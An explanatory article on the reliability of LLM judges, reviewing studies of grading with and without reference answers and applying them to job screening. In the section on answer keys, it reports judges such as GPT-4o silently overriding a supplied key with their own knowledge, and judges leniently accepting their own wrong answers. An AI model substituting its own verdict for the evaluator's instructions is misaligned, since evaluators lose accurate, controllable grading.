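# How reliable large language models are as judges, with and without a right answer to check against

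## What an LLM judge does and what counts as a right answer

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text in response to text. An LLM that can answer an exam question can also mark someone else's answer. A user can paste in the question and the answer, ask for a grade out of ten, and get one. An LLM judge is an LLM asked to score, rank or choose among answers, documents or people. AI developers use LLM judges to compare chatbots and to produce training data, and some employers use them to sort job applications. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that people have adopted LLM judges without enough testing to show how far the verdicts can be trusted.

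The value of an LLM judge's verdict depends heavily on whether there is a ground truth, meaning a correct verdict, fixed independently of the judge, to compare it with. Sometimes there is one, and it is easy to look up. For much of what people now ask LLM judges to decide, there is none, or it becomes available a year after it is needed.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They asked models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

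### What goes in and what comes out

Whoever sets up an LLM judge writes an instruction ("decide which answer is better") and usually some criteria, such as accuracy or clarity. The judge receives these along with the item to evaluate, such as a chatbot's reply, a student essay or a résumé. Sometimes it also receives a reference answer, accepted as correct, to compare the item with.

The criteria matter more than they may seem to, because a one-word criterion leaves a lot open to interpretation. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how several research teams had used LLM judges to rate the "fluency" of news summaries from the same collection, SummEval. The original human raters had a definition, a scale from 1 to 5, and five summaries side by side. One later team wrote its own definition and used a three-point scale. Another kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale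 "disfluency", which is a term for a speech disorder. A third gave no definition. All of these scores are called "fluency", but they may not measure the same thing.

An LLM judge can score one item at a time (single grading), choose the better of two (pairwise grading), or rank a longer list. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so a hundred applicants need a hundred single grades but 4,950 comparisons if every applicant is compared with every other. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that single grading can miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

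Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, divide a judge's output into scores, rankings and selections, and find scores the most common. The judge can also give reasons, which Zheng and colleagues count as an advantage because a person can read them. But an explanation that reads well may have little to do with the verdict. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave models pairs of résumés with equal qualifications and read the models' justifications. In some, the model acknowledged that the two applicants were equal, then preferred one for "better formatting" even though the formatting was much the same.

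### Five situations

One question in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). The answer is 0, and a line of code can check a chatbot's answer against it. This task is verifiable, meaning that a program, a proof checker or an agreed answer key can show whether each answer is right or wrong, so it barely needs an LLM judge.

Other questions have a fixed answer that people can word in many ways. Zheng and colleagues show two chatbots answering a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. One reply gives the letter of the correct option, A, and its text, "the money supply will increase". The other says in a full sentence that the Fed buys bonds to increase the money supply. Both are right, but a program that checks for the letter A would mark the second wrong. Older automatic measures count the words that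 an answer shares with a reference text, which helps a little, but a wrong answer can share most of its words with a right one. An LLM judge given the reference answer only has to recognise that two sentences mean the same thing.

Then there are answers whose correctness is perfectly objective but takes an expert to see. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. A well-known joke proof shows that all horses are the same colour. One horse is the same colour as itself. Now suppose that any group of n horses shares a colour, and take n + 1 horses. Leave out the first, and the rest share a colour; leave out the last, and the rest share a colour; the two groups overlap, so all n + 1 match. The argument sounds fine and fails at exactly one point, the step from one horse to two, where the groups do not overlap. A judge that cannot find that step has no business grading the proof, however polished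 its comments. (If the prover writes the argument in a formal language, a proof checker can settle the matter, and the task becomes a verifiable one.)

When an employer hires a sales manager, whether the choice was good is a matter of fact, but the judge has to decide before the outcome is known, and the employer will see how only the hired candidate performs in the job.

Finally, some questions have no single right answer. One task in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark is to write an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii. One good post may be funnier and another better on local history, and readers can prefer different ones without being wrong. For such questions, researchers can compare the judge's choices only with people's preferences, which vary.

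### One job application contains all five

Suppose a nurse applies for a post in intensive care. The hospital can check the nursing licence against a public register. The advertisement asks for "critical care experience" and the résumé lists "four years in the ICU", so the judge has to match two wordings of one fact. The applicant attaches a treatment protocol written for a previous employer, which is either medically sound or not, but only another clinician could tell. The covering letter claims "strong communicator". The hospital can't verify that from the application, and two ward managers might mean different things by it. The hospital most wants to know how well the nurse will do the job, which will become clear over the next couple of years, if ever.

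Screening software often combines all of this into one number, and an employer can't tell how much of that number comes from the licence and how much from the adjectives. Castleman and colleagues similarly distinguish "hard" skills, which are verifiable competencies with specific systems, from "soft" ones such as passion or social awareness, which they treat as unmeasurable. They add that real hiring data doesn't definitively show who the best applicant was. Recruiters' past decisions are a poor substitute, since recruiters make mistakes and have biases too.

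One way to handle a hard question is to replace it with an easier one. Fuller, Raman and colleagues, in *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, report that most automated recruiting systems rely on proxies, such as a college degree for skill or work ethic. A program can check whether an applicant has a degree, but that check doesn't establish whether a degree is a good sign of work ethic.

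### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which developed in psychology, education and political science, distinguishes reliability from validity. A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict again when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if its verdict measures what it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues explain that random error reduces reliability, while systematic error, which skews verdicts in the same direction each time, reduces validity.

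Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, gives a clear example of low reliability. The campaign group set up ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and sent the same CV to every listing. The scores varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection.

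A screener can easily pass that test and still be a bad screener. About half the employers in Fuller and colleagues' survey filtered out applicants with a gap of more than six months in their work history. Such a rule is perfectly reliable, because it always gives the same résumé the same verdict. But it also rejects an applicant who spent seven months caring for a sick spouse, so its validity is doubtful if the employer wanted to know who can do the job.

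An LLM judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Zheng and colleagues found that when they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept the same choice in only 65% of cases. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised that to 77.5%. The researchers still left the examples out of their main experiments, partly because of the cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

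An evaluator comparing two chatbots over thousands of questions can tolerate some random error because it tends to average out, but averaging doesn't reduce systematic error. A job applicant usually applies once and gets one score, so the applicant is exposed to all of the error in it, whether random or systematic.

### Why 90% agreement can be less than it seems

Where a ground truth exists, the obvious way to test a judge is to count how often it gets the verdict right. That number can flatter. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 85 of them correctly, and an LLM judge marks the answers without seeing the key. The judge also accepts 85 answers, and its verdict agrees with the key on 90. Those three numbers fix the rest:

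| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Answer is wrong | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

There were only 15 wrong answers, and the judge accepted five of them as right, so it missed a third of the errors despite 90% agreement. A wrong answer that the judge accepts as right is called a false positive.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. Here the answer key plays the part of the second rater. A judge that accepted 85% of answers at random would accept a right answer 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of the time and reject a wrong one 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the time, for a chance agreement of 0.745. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

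kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255 ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance. A judge that accepted everything would agree with this key 85% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

But kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If half the answers had been right and the judge had accepted half, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. It therefore helps to know what was in each test set before comparing kappas or raw percentages from two studies. Kappa also doesn't show who is right when the second rater is a person instead of an answer key.

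### Where people use LLM judges, and the "90% of employers"

Most LLM judges are used in AI development. *FairJudge* (2026) describes them as a practical tool for evaluating models and for preference-based alignment, which means training a model towards the answers a judge prefers. A model trained this way also learns from the judge's errors. Developers also use LLM judges to label data, screen text for safety, and identify which retrieved documents are relevant to a question.

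A widely repeated figure in hiring is that 90% of employers screen applicants by machine. Privacy International cites it with a link to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025), an article largely about the merits of one company's AI interviewer. Castleman and colleagues cite the same article but add "allegedly". The article's wording, that more than 90% of employers use an automated system "to filter or rank" applications, closely matches a sentence in *Hidden Workers*, which is very probably where the figure began.

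The 90% figure has changed a good deal since the original survey. Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, all at companies with at least 50 employees, and 63% said they used a recruitment management system, software that handles job advertising and candidate scoring. The 90% refers to employers who used their system to filter or rank candidates (94% for middle-skill jobs, 92% for high-skill ones). An employer without a system can't filter with it, so this must be a share of the 63%, or just under 60% of the employers surveyed. The figure is also not about LLMs, since the survey dates from January and February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT.

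*The State of AI in HR 2026*, from SHRM, the American professional association for human resources, gives a sounder current number. In December 2025, 39% of the HR professionals surveyed said their HR department used AI, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. The 27% overstates the use of AI to judge applicants, because it includes tools that schedule interviews or place job advertisements. The exact percentages are unreliable, because the sample is an unweighted panel and the report gives its size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Large employers were much more likely to use AI in HR, with 60% of organisations with 5,000 or more staff doing so, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. Among respondents, 56% said they did not formally measure whether their AI investments succeeded.

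Some estimates are higher. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, from the résumé company MyPerfectResume, reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, based on a March 2026 poll of 1,000 American HR employees. I trust SHRM's figure more, but the gap between the two suggests how much the result depends on whom the pollster asks and what counts as "use".

No one knows how many employers use LLMs in particular to do the judging. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use off-the-shelf general-purpose models, and say that business secrecy makes reliable statistics unavailable. *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, draws on evidence volunteered by over 30 employers. It concludes that many of those automating recruitment are probably leaving some decisions to software without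 meaningful human involvement.

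## Grading against a known answer

Suppose a hospital gives nursing applicants a drug-calculation test, and the answer key lists a pump setting of 12.5 ml an hour. One applicant types "12.5", another types "twelve and a half", and a third writes "12.5 ml an hour, because the patient needs 25 mg an hour and the bag holds 2 mg per ml". All three are right, and an LLM judge with the key can accept them without doing the calculation itself.

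### From reply to verdict

The judge first finds the final answer in the reply, which may be a single number or a page of working. It then decides whether that answer is equivalent to the reference answer and returns a verdict that a script can count, usually one word or letter.

The judge's instructions can be very short. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested AI models on maths questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. They asked the judge whether a model's answer matched the correct one and told it to reply only "Correct" or "Incorrect", without showing it the exam question.

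A much longer prompt comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for this kind of grading. The prompt is mostly examples. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as correct, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" counts as incorrect, and "I don't know" gets a third grade, "not attempted". If the correct answer is 120k, then 115k and 124k pass but 113k fails. Someone has to settle such rules before the grading starts, and different rules would give the same replies different grades.

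Neither prompt asks the judge to check the reasoning, so a chatbot that reaches the right number by a bad argument gets full marks. Some judges accept even empty replies when grading against an answer key.

### When to use a program instead

If the reply is only a number, or has the number in an agreed place, a short program can compare that number with the answer key. The program costs almost nothing to run, always grades the same reply the same way, and follows a rule that anyone can read. The hospital could allow this by giving applicants a box that accepts only a number.

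Programs often fail to identify the final answer in free text. A program that took the last number in the third applicant's reply as the answer would get 2. Park and colleagues tried similar rules on 95,072 replies to questions with whole-number answers, and the rules found a final answer in only 74.1% of the replies.

Answers in words are even harder to grade. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people check 141 short answers to factual questions and compared their verdicts with those of exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it has the same words as a reference. Exact matching accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 right ones, or 42%. A looser program, which accepts any answer that contains a reference, rejected only 19 right answers but accepted two wrong ones.

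A program that compares replies with the known answer is more reliable when it accepts a reply than when it rejects one. An evaluator who can't control the format of the replies could let the program accept exact matches and send the rest to an LLM judge.

### How well judges do with a good key

The best result for an LLM judge comes from Park and colleagues. They compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of their rule-based program on the 70,431 replies where the program could find an answer. The two agreed on 99.31%. Of the 483 disagreements, GPT-5 was more lenient in 351 and stricter in 132.

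Most of those 483 were probably the program's mistakes. When a reply put its answer in a marked box or contained only the answer, the program and GPT-5 disagreed on 20 of 44,982 replies. Nearly all the other disagreements arose where the program had to guess which number was the answer. Typically it took an intermediate figure from a long derivation, while GPT-5 read the answer the reply stated. This would also explain why GPT-5 looked lenient, since a program that reads the wrong number will usually mark a right answer wrong.

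The result is impressive but narrow. It covers only whole-number answers, which are the easiest to compare, and it leaves out the quarter of replies that the program couldn't read. A third of the exam questions have fractions, algebraic expressions or other forms as answers. Park and colleagues most needed an LLM judge for those questions, and they had no independent check on its verdicts on them.

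In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a harder comparison. They collected questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the official replies. One question was whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless", a classification that requires extra fire-safety equipment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the question, the official reply and an AI model's answer. It returned 1 if the answer was factually correct and comprehensive enough, and 0 if not.

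Two of the researchers also graded answers by hand. GPT-4o's verdict matched the human one 88.3% of the time. In 10.8% of cases it rejected an answer that the humans accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. It therefore rejected 15% of the right answers but accepted only about 3% of the wrong ones, and its kappa with the humans comes to about 0.74. GPT-4o had written these answers itself, so any bias towards its own answers was too weak to make it lenient.

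GPT-4o was too strict mostly when the official reply was short. It treated that reply as the complete answer and marked models down for adding more specific details. Less often, it was too lenient and accepted generic answers that left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

The drop from 99.31% to 88.3% doesn't show how much better GPT-5 is than GPT-4o, because the tasks are so different. Two numbers are either equal or not, but whether an answer is "comprehensive enough" is partly a matter of opinion. People grading with the same answer key also disagree about such cases.

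*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely models agree with human annotators when both grade against a reference answer. Researchers at NVIDIA had three trained annotators compare 1,994 answers with reference answers and score each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801. Of the 54 models given the same task, 27 agreed with the annotators roughly as well as the annotators agreed with each other, or better. The best model reached a kappa of about 0.81 with the annotators.

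Newer models didn't always agree more closely with the human annotators. Scores from Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, had a correlation of 0.880 with the average human score, compared with 0.809 for the chat version of GPT-5. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 made more mistakes, because annotators make them too. But it suggests that an old and fairly cheap model can grade about as well as a new one when it has the answer key.

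### Keys that leave out right answers

The answer key for a factual question is usually a short list of accepted answers, which can be incomplete, out of date or partly wrong. In one case Feng and colleagues describe, the question is where a river begins and ends, but the answer key gives only where it ends.

A judge that follows an incomplete answer key will reject right answers. Across 624 answers, Feng and colleagues found that a judge given only the reference answers wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5. Most of those rejections came from incomplete references. Averaging several runs wouldn't help, since each run relies on the same references.

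Feng and colleagues then built a grader called FactForm, which accepts any answer that matches a reference. If there is no match, it consults a short note of facts from Wikipedia. A model writes the note from the question alone, so the answer under review can't influence which facts go in. The researchers compared FactForm with older methods on 384 new answers that people had fact-checked:

| Grader | Average credit given to wrong answers | Average credit withheld from right answers |
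|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Answer contains a reference | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| LLM judge with references only | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

Exact matching did far worse here than on the earlier answers, probably because many of the new ones were full sentences from chatbots.

FactForm withheld much less credit from right answers than the ordinary LLM judge did, but it gave more credit to wrong ones and cost about four times as much per answer. The ordinary judge was more accurate where the references were already good. When Feng and colleagues ran the graders on GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the ordinary judges. Improving the references may therefore be a safer choice than using a more elaborate grader.

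Errors that mostly go one way can also lead developers to bad decisions. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to answer only when it is confident enough, and compares several formulas for adjusting its stated confidence. The developer keeps the formula that best predicts which answers the grader will mark right. If the grader rejects many right answers, a formula that lowers the chatbot's confidence will look better than it is.

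Feng and colleagues saw this happen in a pilot study that graded answers by exact matching. At an 80% confidence cut-off, the chosen formulas withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 answers than the chatbots' unadjusted confidence did, but only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the harm was much smaller and may have been zero. LLM judges given the reference answers chose formulas as well as human graders did on the pilot answers, but not on the new ones.

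### Judges that overrule the key

A judge may also ignore the key and rely on its own knowledge instead. Lee and colleagues tested this by deliberately giving judges wrong keys. One question was who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and the correct answer is Gianluigi Buffon. In a "random swap", the researchers changed the key to Joyce John II, a name from elsewhere in the same question set. In a "plausible swap", they changed it to Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

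They also prepared two replies to each question, one with the original answer and one with the swapped answer. The judge graded both replies, first with the original key and then with the swapped key, and was supposed to accept only the reply that matched the key it was given. Exactly one of the two replies matches each key, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%.

Lee and colleagues ran 13 judges on four collections of questions. The damage was worst on SciQ, a set of science questions. These are some of the accuracies there with random swaps:

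| Judge | Original key | Swapped key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

With the swapped key, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the replies that matched the key. Llama 3.3 did worse than a judge that rejects everything, because it also accepted many replies that gave the true answer but contradicted the key. Plausible swaps did less harm, but GPT-4o's score still fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on the same questions.

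In another version of the test, the researchers picked questions that a judge had answered differently from the original key, and used the judge's answer as the new key. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the procedure when the key matched their own answer. Judges were also more likely to follow a swapped key on questions about fast-changing facts, where their knowledge is probably weaker.

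Clearer instructions helped GPT-4o only partly. Telling it to rely on the key alone, even if the key contradicted its own knowledge, reduced the loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, and the written reasoning shows that the model was overriding the key. When the key gave "Bing Russell" as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the model wrote that the key was incorrect and that the enemy is Shere Khan, then failed a reply that matched the key.

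For a general-knowledge quiz, a judge that flagged keys that look wrong would be useful. A person marking exams would also query a key that said Bing Russell hunts Mowgli. But a judge that silently replaces the key with its own opinion isn't doing what the evaluator asked, and sometimes the key is right for reasons the judge can't know. For example, a hospital might require two nurses to check a drug that most hospitals let one nurse check. If its test asks about that rule, the judge should mark by the hospital's policy, not by common practice.

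GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections, with either kind of swap. This casts doubt on Lee and colleagues' claim that the problem is a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so today's strongest models probably follow the key well too, although the study didn't include them. Anyone who uses a smaller or older model to save money can test it the same way with a few deliberately wrong keys.

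### What the judge needs to see

Some tasks have many acceptable answers but still have facts to check them against. Two good summaries of a news story can include different details, but both have to agree with the story. To grade a summary, an evaluator could give the judge the story, a reference summary, or both.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared these options on seven public benchmarks, changing only what the judge saw. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

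The LLM-AggreFact benchmark tests whether a judge can spot claims that a source doesn't support. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but even the cheapest scored far higher with the source than any judge did without it.

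All three researchers work for a company, Hosho. Before running the experiments, they wrote down 83 testable predictions, most with a numerical threshold. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold and 50 at least went in the expected direction. Most of the numerical predictions they drew from their theory failed, which they report openly. The LLM-AggreFact result doesn't depend on the theory, because it comes from comparing verdicts with the benchmark's existing labels.

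Reference answers helped when a question had a single right answer but did harm on news summaries, even though the reference summary was correct. When the judge saw the article, a larger share of the errors it reported were real. Adding the reference summary alongside the article wiped out 82% of that gain. With only the reference summary, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it had with neither the reference nor the article.

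The likely reason is that a single reference summary leaves out much of what an accurate summary could include. If the article mentions a road closure but the reference doesn't, a judge may treat the closure as invented when it appears in the summary being graded.

The judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors when given only the most relevant 11% of the source. A plausible but unrelated text of the same length was worse than no text, raising the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

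False complaints matter more when a system acts on them. In a test of instruction following, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without any comments, the share rose to 87% instead.

In hiring, an employer might give the judge a star employee's résumé, much like a reference summary, and ask which applicants measure up. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this, but good applicants differ from one another at least as much as good summaries do, so the judge could easily mark people down for having a different career from the star employee's. For checking a claim such as "four years in the ICU", the employment record would be a better reference.

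## Grading correctness without a known answer

When a question has no reference answer, an LLM judge has to do much of the work of answering it, and will probably grade wrongly where it would have answered wrongly. Suppose a nurse attaches a treatment protocol to a job application, and the protocol gives a dose of 5 mg where the right dose is 0.5 mg. The hospital has no answer key for the protocol, so the judge will catch the mistake only if it can recall or work out the right dose.

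One finance question shows how this happens. Abigail leases some telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each lease year, and the task is to find her lease expense for 2023. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, and the lease ran for nine months of 2023, so the answer is $7,875. A judge that overlooks the start date will get $10,500, so it will accept that wrong answer and reject the right one.

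But checking an answer can be easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can check that 83 × 97 works. A judge can also notice a mistake in the working, such as a wrong subtraction, without knowing the final answer. Researchers therefore need to measure how closely a model's grading ability follows its problem-solving ability.

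### When the judge doesn't know the answer either

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) reports the most direct test. Financial professionals wrote the 160 questions in its BFF-Bench dataset, including the one about Abigail's telephones, and spent about an hour on each question and its reference answer. The researchers also used the 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built for their study of LLM judges.

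MT-Bench already had reference answers for those 40 questions, written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, so evaluators who had used them had graded against flawed answers. The researchers corrected all 15 before continuing.

Six models answered the 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Three expert annotators marked each response, counting it as wrong if it contained any mistake. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then judged the remaining responses under three conditions: with no reference answer, with the judge's own answer to the question as the reference, and with a human expert's answer as the reference.

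Because the experts had also marked the judges' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions that a judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. These are the kappas between judge and experts in pairwise grading, where every pair has one right and one wrong response:

| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
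| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with the experts much less on questions it had itself answered incorrectly. Most of the trouble came from not knowing the answer, since GPT-4o's kappa on the same questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it received a human reference. Those questions may also be harder, which would make the answers more difficult for anyone to grade.

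Having the judge answer the question first and then use its answer for comparison helped with this problem only when that answer was right. When it was wrong, the method didn't help Phi-4 and made the other four judges worse. Without an answer key, an evaluator can't tell whether the judge's answer is right.

Grading single answers was harder still. On questions the judges had answered incorrectly, their kappas without a reference ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, close to chance. Human references raised them to between 0.56 and 0.81. A small judge with a good reference also did better than a large one without a reference. Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.54 on the questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it couldn't, while GPT-4o without a reference had kappas of 0.46 and 0.16.

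The judges were also more likely to accept a wrong response when they had written it themselves, especially with no reference or with their own answer as the reference. We would expect this if a judge makes the same mistake when answering and when grading.

A human doesn't have to write the reference, however. For the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges its expert-checked answers as references. The average kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with none, though the uncertainty ranges of the first two figures overlap. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers deliberately made the references wrong. An evaluator could therefore let a model draft the answer key, as long as an expert checks every answer.

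All five judges were 2024 models. A current model would answer more of these questions correctly, so it would probably grade more of them correctly without a known answer. The experiment doesn't show whether a current model's grading becomes similarly unreliable on the harder questions that it still gets wrong.

### Does a better solver make a better judge?

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had already compared the two abilities. GPT-4o answered exam questions, logic puzzles, contest maths and programming problems with known answers, several times each. The researchers kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs in which both answers came from the same model and looked much alike.

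Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and scored a point only if it favoured the right answer without contradicting itself. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues compare these scores with the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison is a little harsh, because a judge that tossed a coin each time would pick the right answer in both orders for only 25% of pairs. The researchers had also selected the questions because GPT-4o struggled with them.

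Models that reason at length before answering did much better. The best of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting.

Tan and colleagues also asked four models to solve the underlying problems. These are the percentages each model got right as a solver and as a judge:

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
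|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Three of the four models have similar overall scores for judging and solving, partly because their differences in maths and coding offset each other. All four were better at judging maths than at solving it, perhaps because a wrong line in a calculation is easy to spot, but they were worse at judging code than at writing it. Two programs can look equally sensible and differ only on some unusual input that a reader may not think to try. An employer who sets applicants a programming task should therefore run their code on test cases before asking an LLM which version is better.

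With only 56 maths pairs and 42 coding pairs, the size of these gaps is uncertain. Similar totals don't show that a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve. *No Free Labels* provides stronger evidence that it does, because it sorts the results question by question.

### Proofs, and the good news about averages

A proof often has no final answer to check, so the grader has to find any step that doesn't hold and decide how much it matters. A reference proof helps less than an answer key because a correct proof can take a completely different approach.

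Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ProofAutoGrader, a grader that runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Fourteen AI models wrote proofs for 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and human experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. ProofAutoGrader graded the same proofs using a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Its average grade for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones.

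These results suggest that LLMs can grade proofs almost as well as experts, but models did less well when the same researchers asked them to grade 1,000 single proofs, this time without a reference solution or guidelines. The models had to label each proof correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The four categories were about equally common, so guessing would match the experts on roughly 25% of proofs. The best model, OpenAI's o3, matched them on 54.0%.

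Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. ProofAutoGrader had more information, and its results were averages over many problems. Luong and colleagues changed both at once, so their results don't show how much each one matters, though the effect of averaging is easy to calculate.

Think of the judge's grade as the expert's grade plus two errors: a bias that is the same for every proof, and a random error that differs from proof to proof. If the random errors are independent, their typical effect on the average is the typical error on one proof divided by the square root of the number of proofs. For a judge that is typically off by 2 points and grades 60 proofs by the same model, this gives

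2 / √60 ≈ 0.26

so the model's average will be off by about a quarter of a point. But if the judge also gives every proof 1 point too many, the average over 60 proofs will still be 1 point too high, and so will the average over 6,000.

A correlation doesn't show whether a judge is too generous, because it measures only whether the judge's averages rise and fall with the experts'. A judge that added a point to every grade could still have a correlation of 1. This may not matter for ranking models, as long as the judge is equally generous to all of them.

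The correlation is also higher when the models differ a lot in quality. On the harder problems, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.9% to 65.7% of the available points, or about 0.2 to 4.6 points out of 7. Averaged over 30 problems, a random error of 2 points per proof shrinks to about 0.37 points, which is small compared with that range. When Luong and colleagues ran ProofAutoGrader on 170 of their own experimental systems, the correlation fell to 0.87, possibly because many of those systems were close in quality.

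They still recommend that people check individual grades. ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed serious logical errors and sometimes marked down correct proofs that took an unusual approach.

### Errors that don't cancel

Real judges do have biases of this kind. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted subtle errors in correct solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each meant to lose a certain number of points. Human experts graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.35 points too many, and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24.

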